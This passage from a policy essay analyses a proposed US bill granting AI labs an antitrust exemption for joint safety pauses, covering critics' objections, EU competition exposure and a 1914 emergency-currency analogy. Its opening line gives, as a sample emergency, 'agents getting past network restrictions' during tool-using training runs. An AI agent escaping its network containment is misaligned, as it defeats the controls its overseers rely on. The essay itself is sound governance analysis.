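The notice could be short. It might name the danger as "agents getting past network restrictions" and the scope as "training runs in which models can use tools, for 72 hours". The bill does not specify how to deliver the notice or whether each lab must send its own. The Justice Department could settle both questions in advance with a form and an address that someone checks at weekends.

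### The fight over an exemption

Technology groups, AI safety organisations and conservative think tanks supported the bill. Google was the only frontier developer among the supporters Banks quoted. *S5105*, on the tracking site PolicyRisk, listed no recorded votes on the bill as of August 30.

Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported in September that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the bill earlier that year. The bill looked like a faster route to legal protection, but the exemption does not appear to have become law. The proposal began as a response to Chinese espionage. It became part of the debate over the pace of AI development after Dario Amodei called for a waiver five days before Gold's report and customers sued four companies over an alleged slowdown the day after it.

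The timing hurt the bill. *Smackdown for AI companies seeking 'antitrust exemption'* (Mark, 2026) reported that on September 15 two Republican senators criticised the idea of an exemption. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for more regulation while seeking permission to agree on limits among themselves. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* described a request to Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The "moat" in the title is business slang for whatever keeps competitors out.

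That suspicion is reasonable when the request is for a general slowdown, which tends to favour the companies in front. It is less convincing against a three-day stop after an accident. But the Schiff-Banks bill does not distinguish between them. It sets no limit on how long a delay may last, and the risks it covers include AI that improves itself, so labs could try to use it for a slowdown of many months. A version with a time limit would be easier to defend as an emergency measure.

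Zephyr Teachout, a law professor, objects to any special treatment for AI companies. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), she writes that companies are announcing plans for "illegally dangerous products" while asking for their own regulator, federal preemption of state laws, and immunity from laws against collusion. Her argument works well against a company that wants an exemption before it will make its own product safe, but it does not help a careful lab that needs to tell a careless one to stop.

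Hanley and Rao (*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, 2026) call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse" and favour structuring safety talks so that they don't need one. They are probably right that labs can share warnings and fixes under existing law. But a binding agreement to keep products from customers would still be risky, however carefully the labs structured their talks.

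Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a special exemption. The Chamber asked them about slowing or coordinating the release of new capabilities, so their answers apply more to pacing than to emergencies. Several wanted guidance or review letters, and one stressed that the agencies should reply promptly. The same expert noted that industries have often used safety to justify standards that suppressed competition. Another preferred regulation, arguing that the major developers had shown they lacked the incentive to protect the public.

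One of these experts shared the panel's preference for guidance, because the agencies could easily amend or withdraw it, but opposed letting them weigh safety against lost competition, partly because *Professional Engineers* arguably forbids doing so. If it does, guidance cannot make a joint pause safe from private suits, because only Congress can change the statute that the Court was interpreting. Guidance that is easy to withdraw is also less reassuring to a lab that may need it years later, and the agencies did withdraw their general guidelines in 2024.

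### A US waiver would not bind the EU

The EU has its own ban on agreements that restrict competition, which can apply to American companies when their agreement affects the European market. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. A lab with $50 billion in revenue could therefore be fined up to $5 billion for a pause that Congress had expressly allowed.

The legal risk in Europe depends on what the labs agree to stop. A three-day halt to internal tests in California would hardly affect European customers, but a joint decision to withhold a finished model from sale might affect them. The labs could leave Europe out of the agreement, but then a model they considered too dangerous for Americans would stay on sale there.

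EU law allows some agreements that restrict competition if the benefits reach consumers, the restriction is necessary, and enough competition remains. The European Commission can also offer reassurance in advance. In April 2020 it sent a "comfort letter" to a group of generic drugmakers that wanted to coordinate production of scarce hospital medicines. AI labs could ask for similar reassurance, but they would need to ask separately in Britain, which has its own competition law.

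### Emergency currency as a model

Emergency currency was ready in 1914 because Congress had authorised it six years earlier and the Treasury had already printed the notes. An exemption for AI labs would need similar preparation, including draft notices, internal controls and an official available at weekends.

The Schiff-Banks bill puts no pressure on labs to end a pause, because it has nothing like the rising tax that pushed banks to retire their emergency notes. Congress could add a time limit, for example by protecting a joint pause for 14 days and requiring the Justice Department's approval for anything longer.

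Congress extended the Aldrich-Vreeland Act, the 1908 emergency currency law, before World War I began. But it let the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lapse, and an AI lab that discovered a dangerous model during the gap could not have relied on that law's protections.
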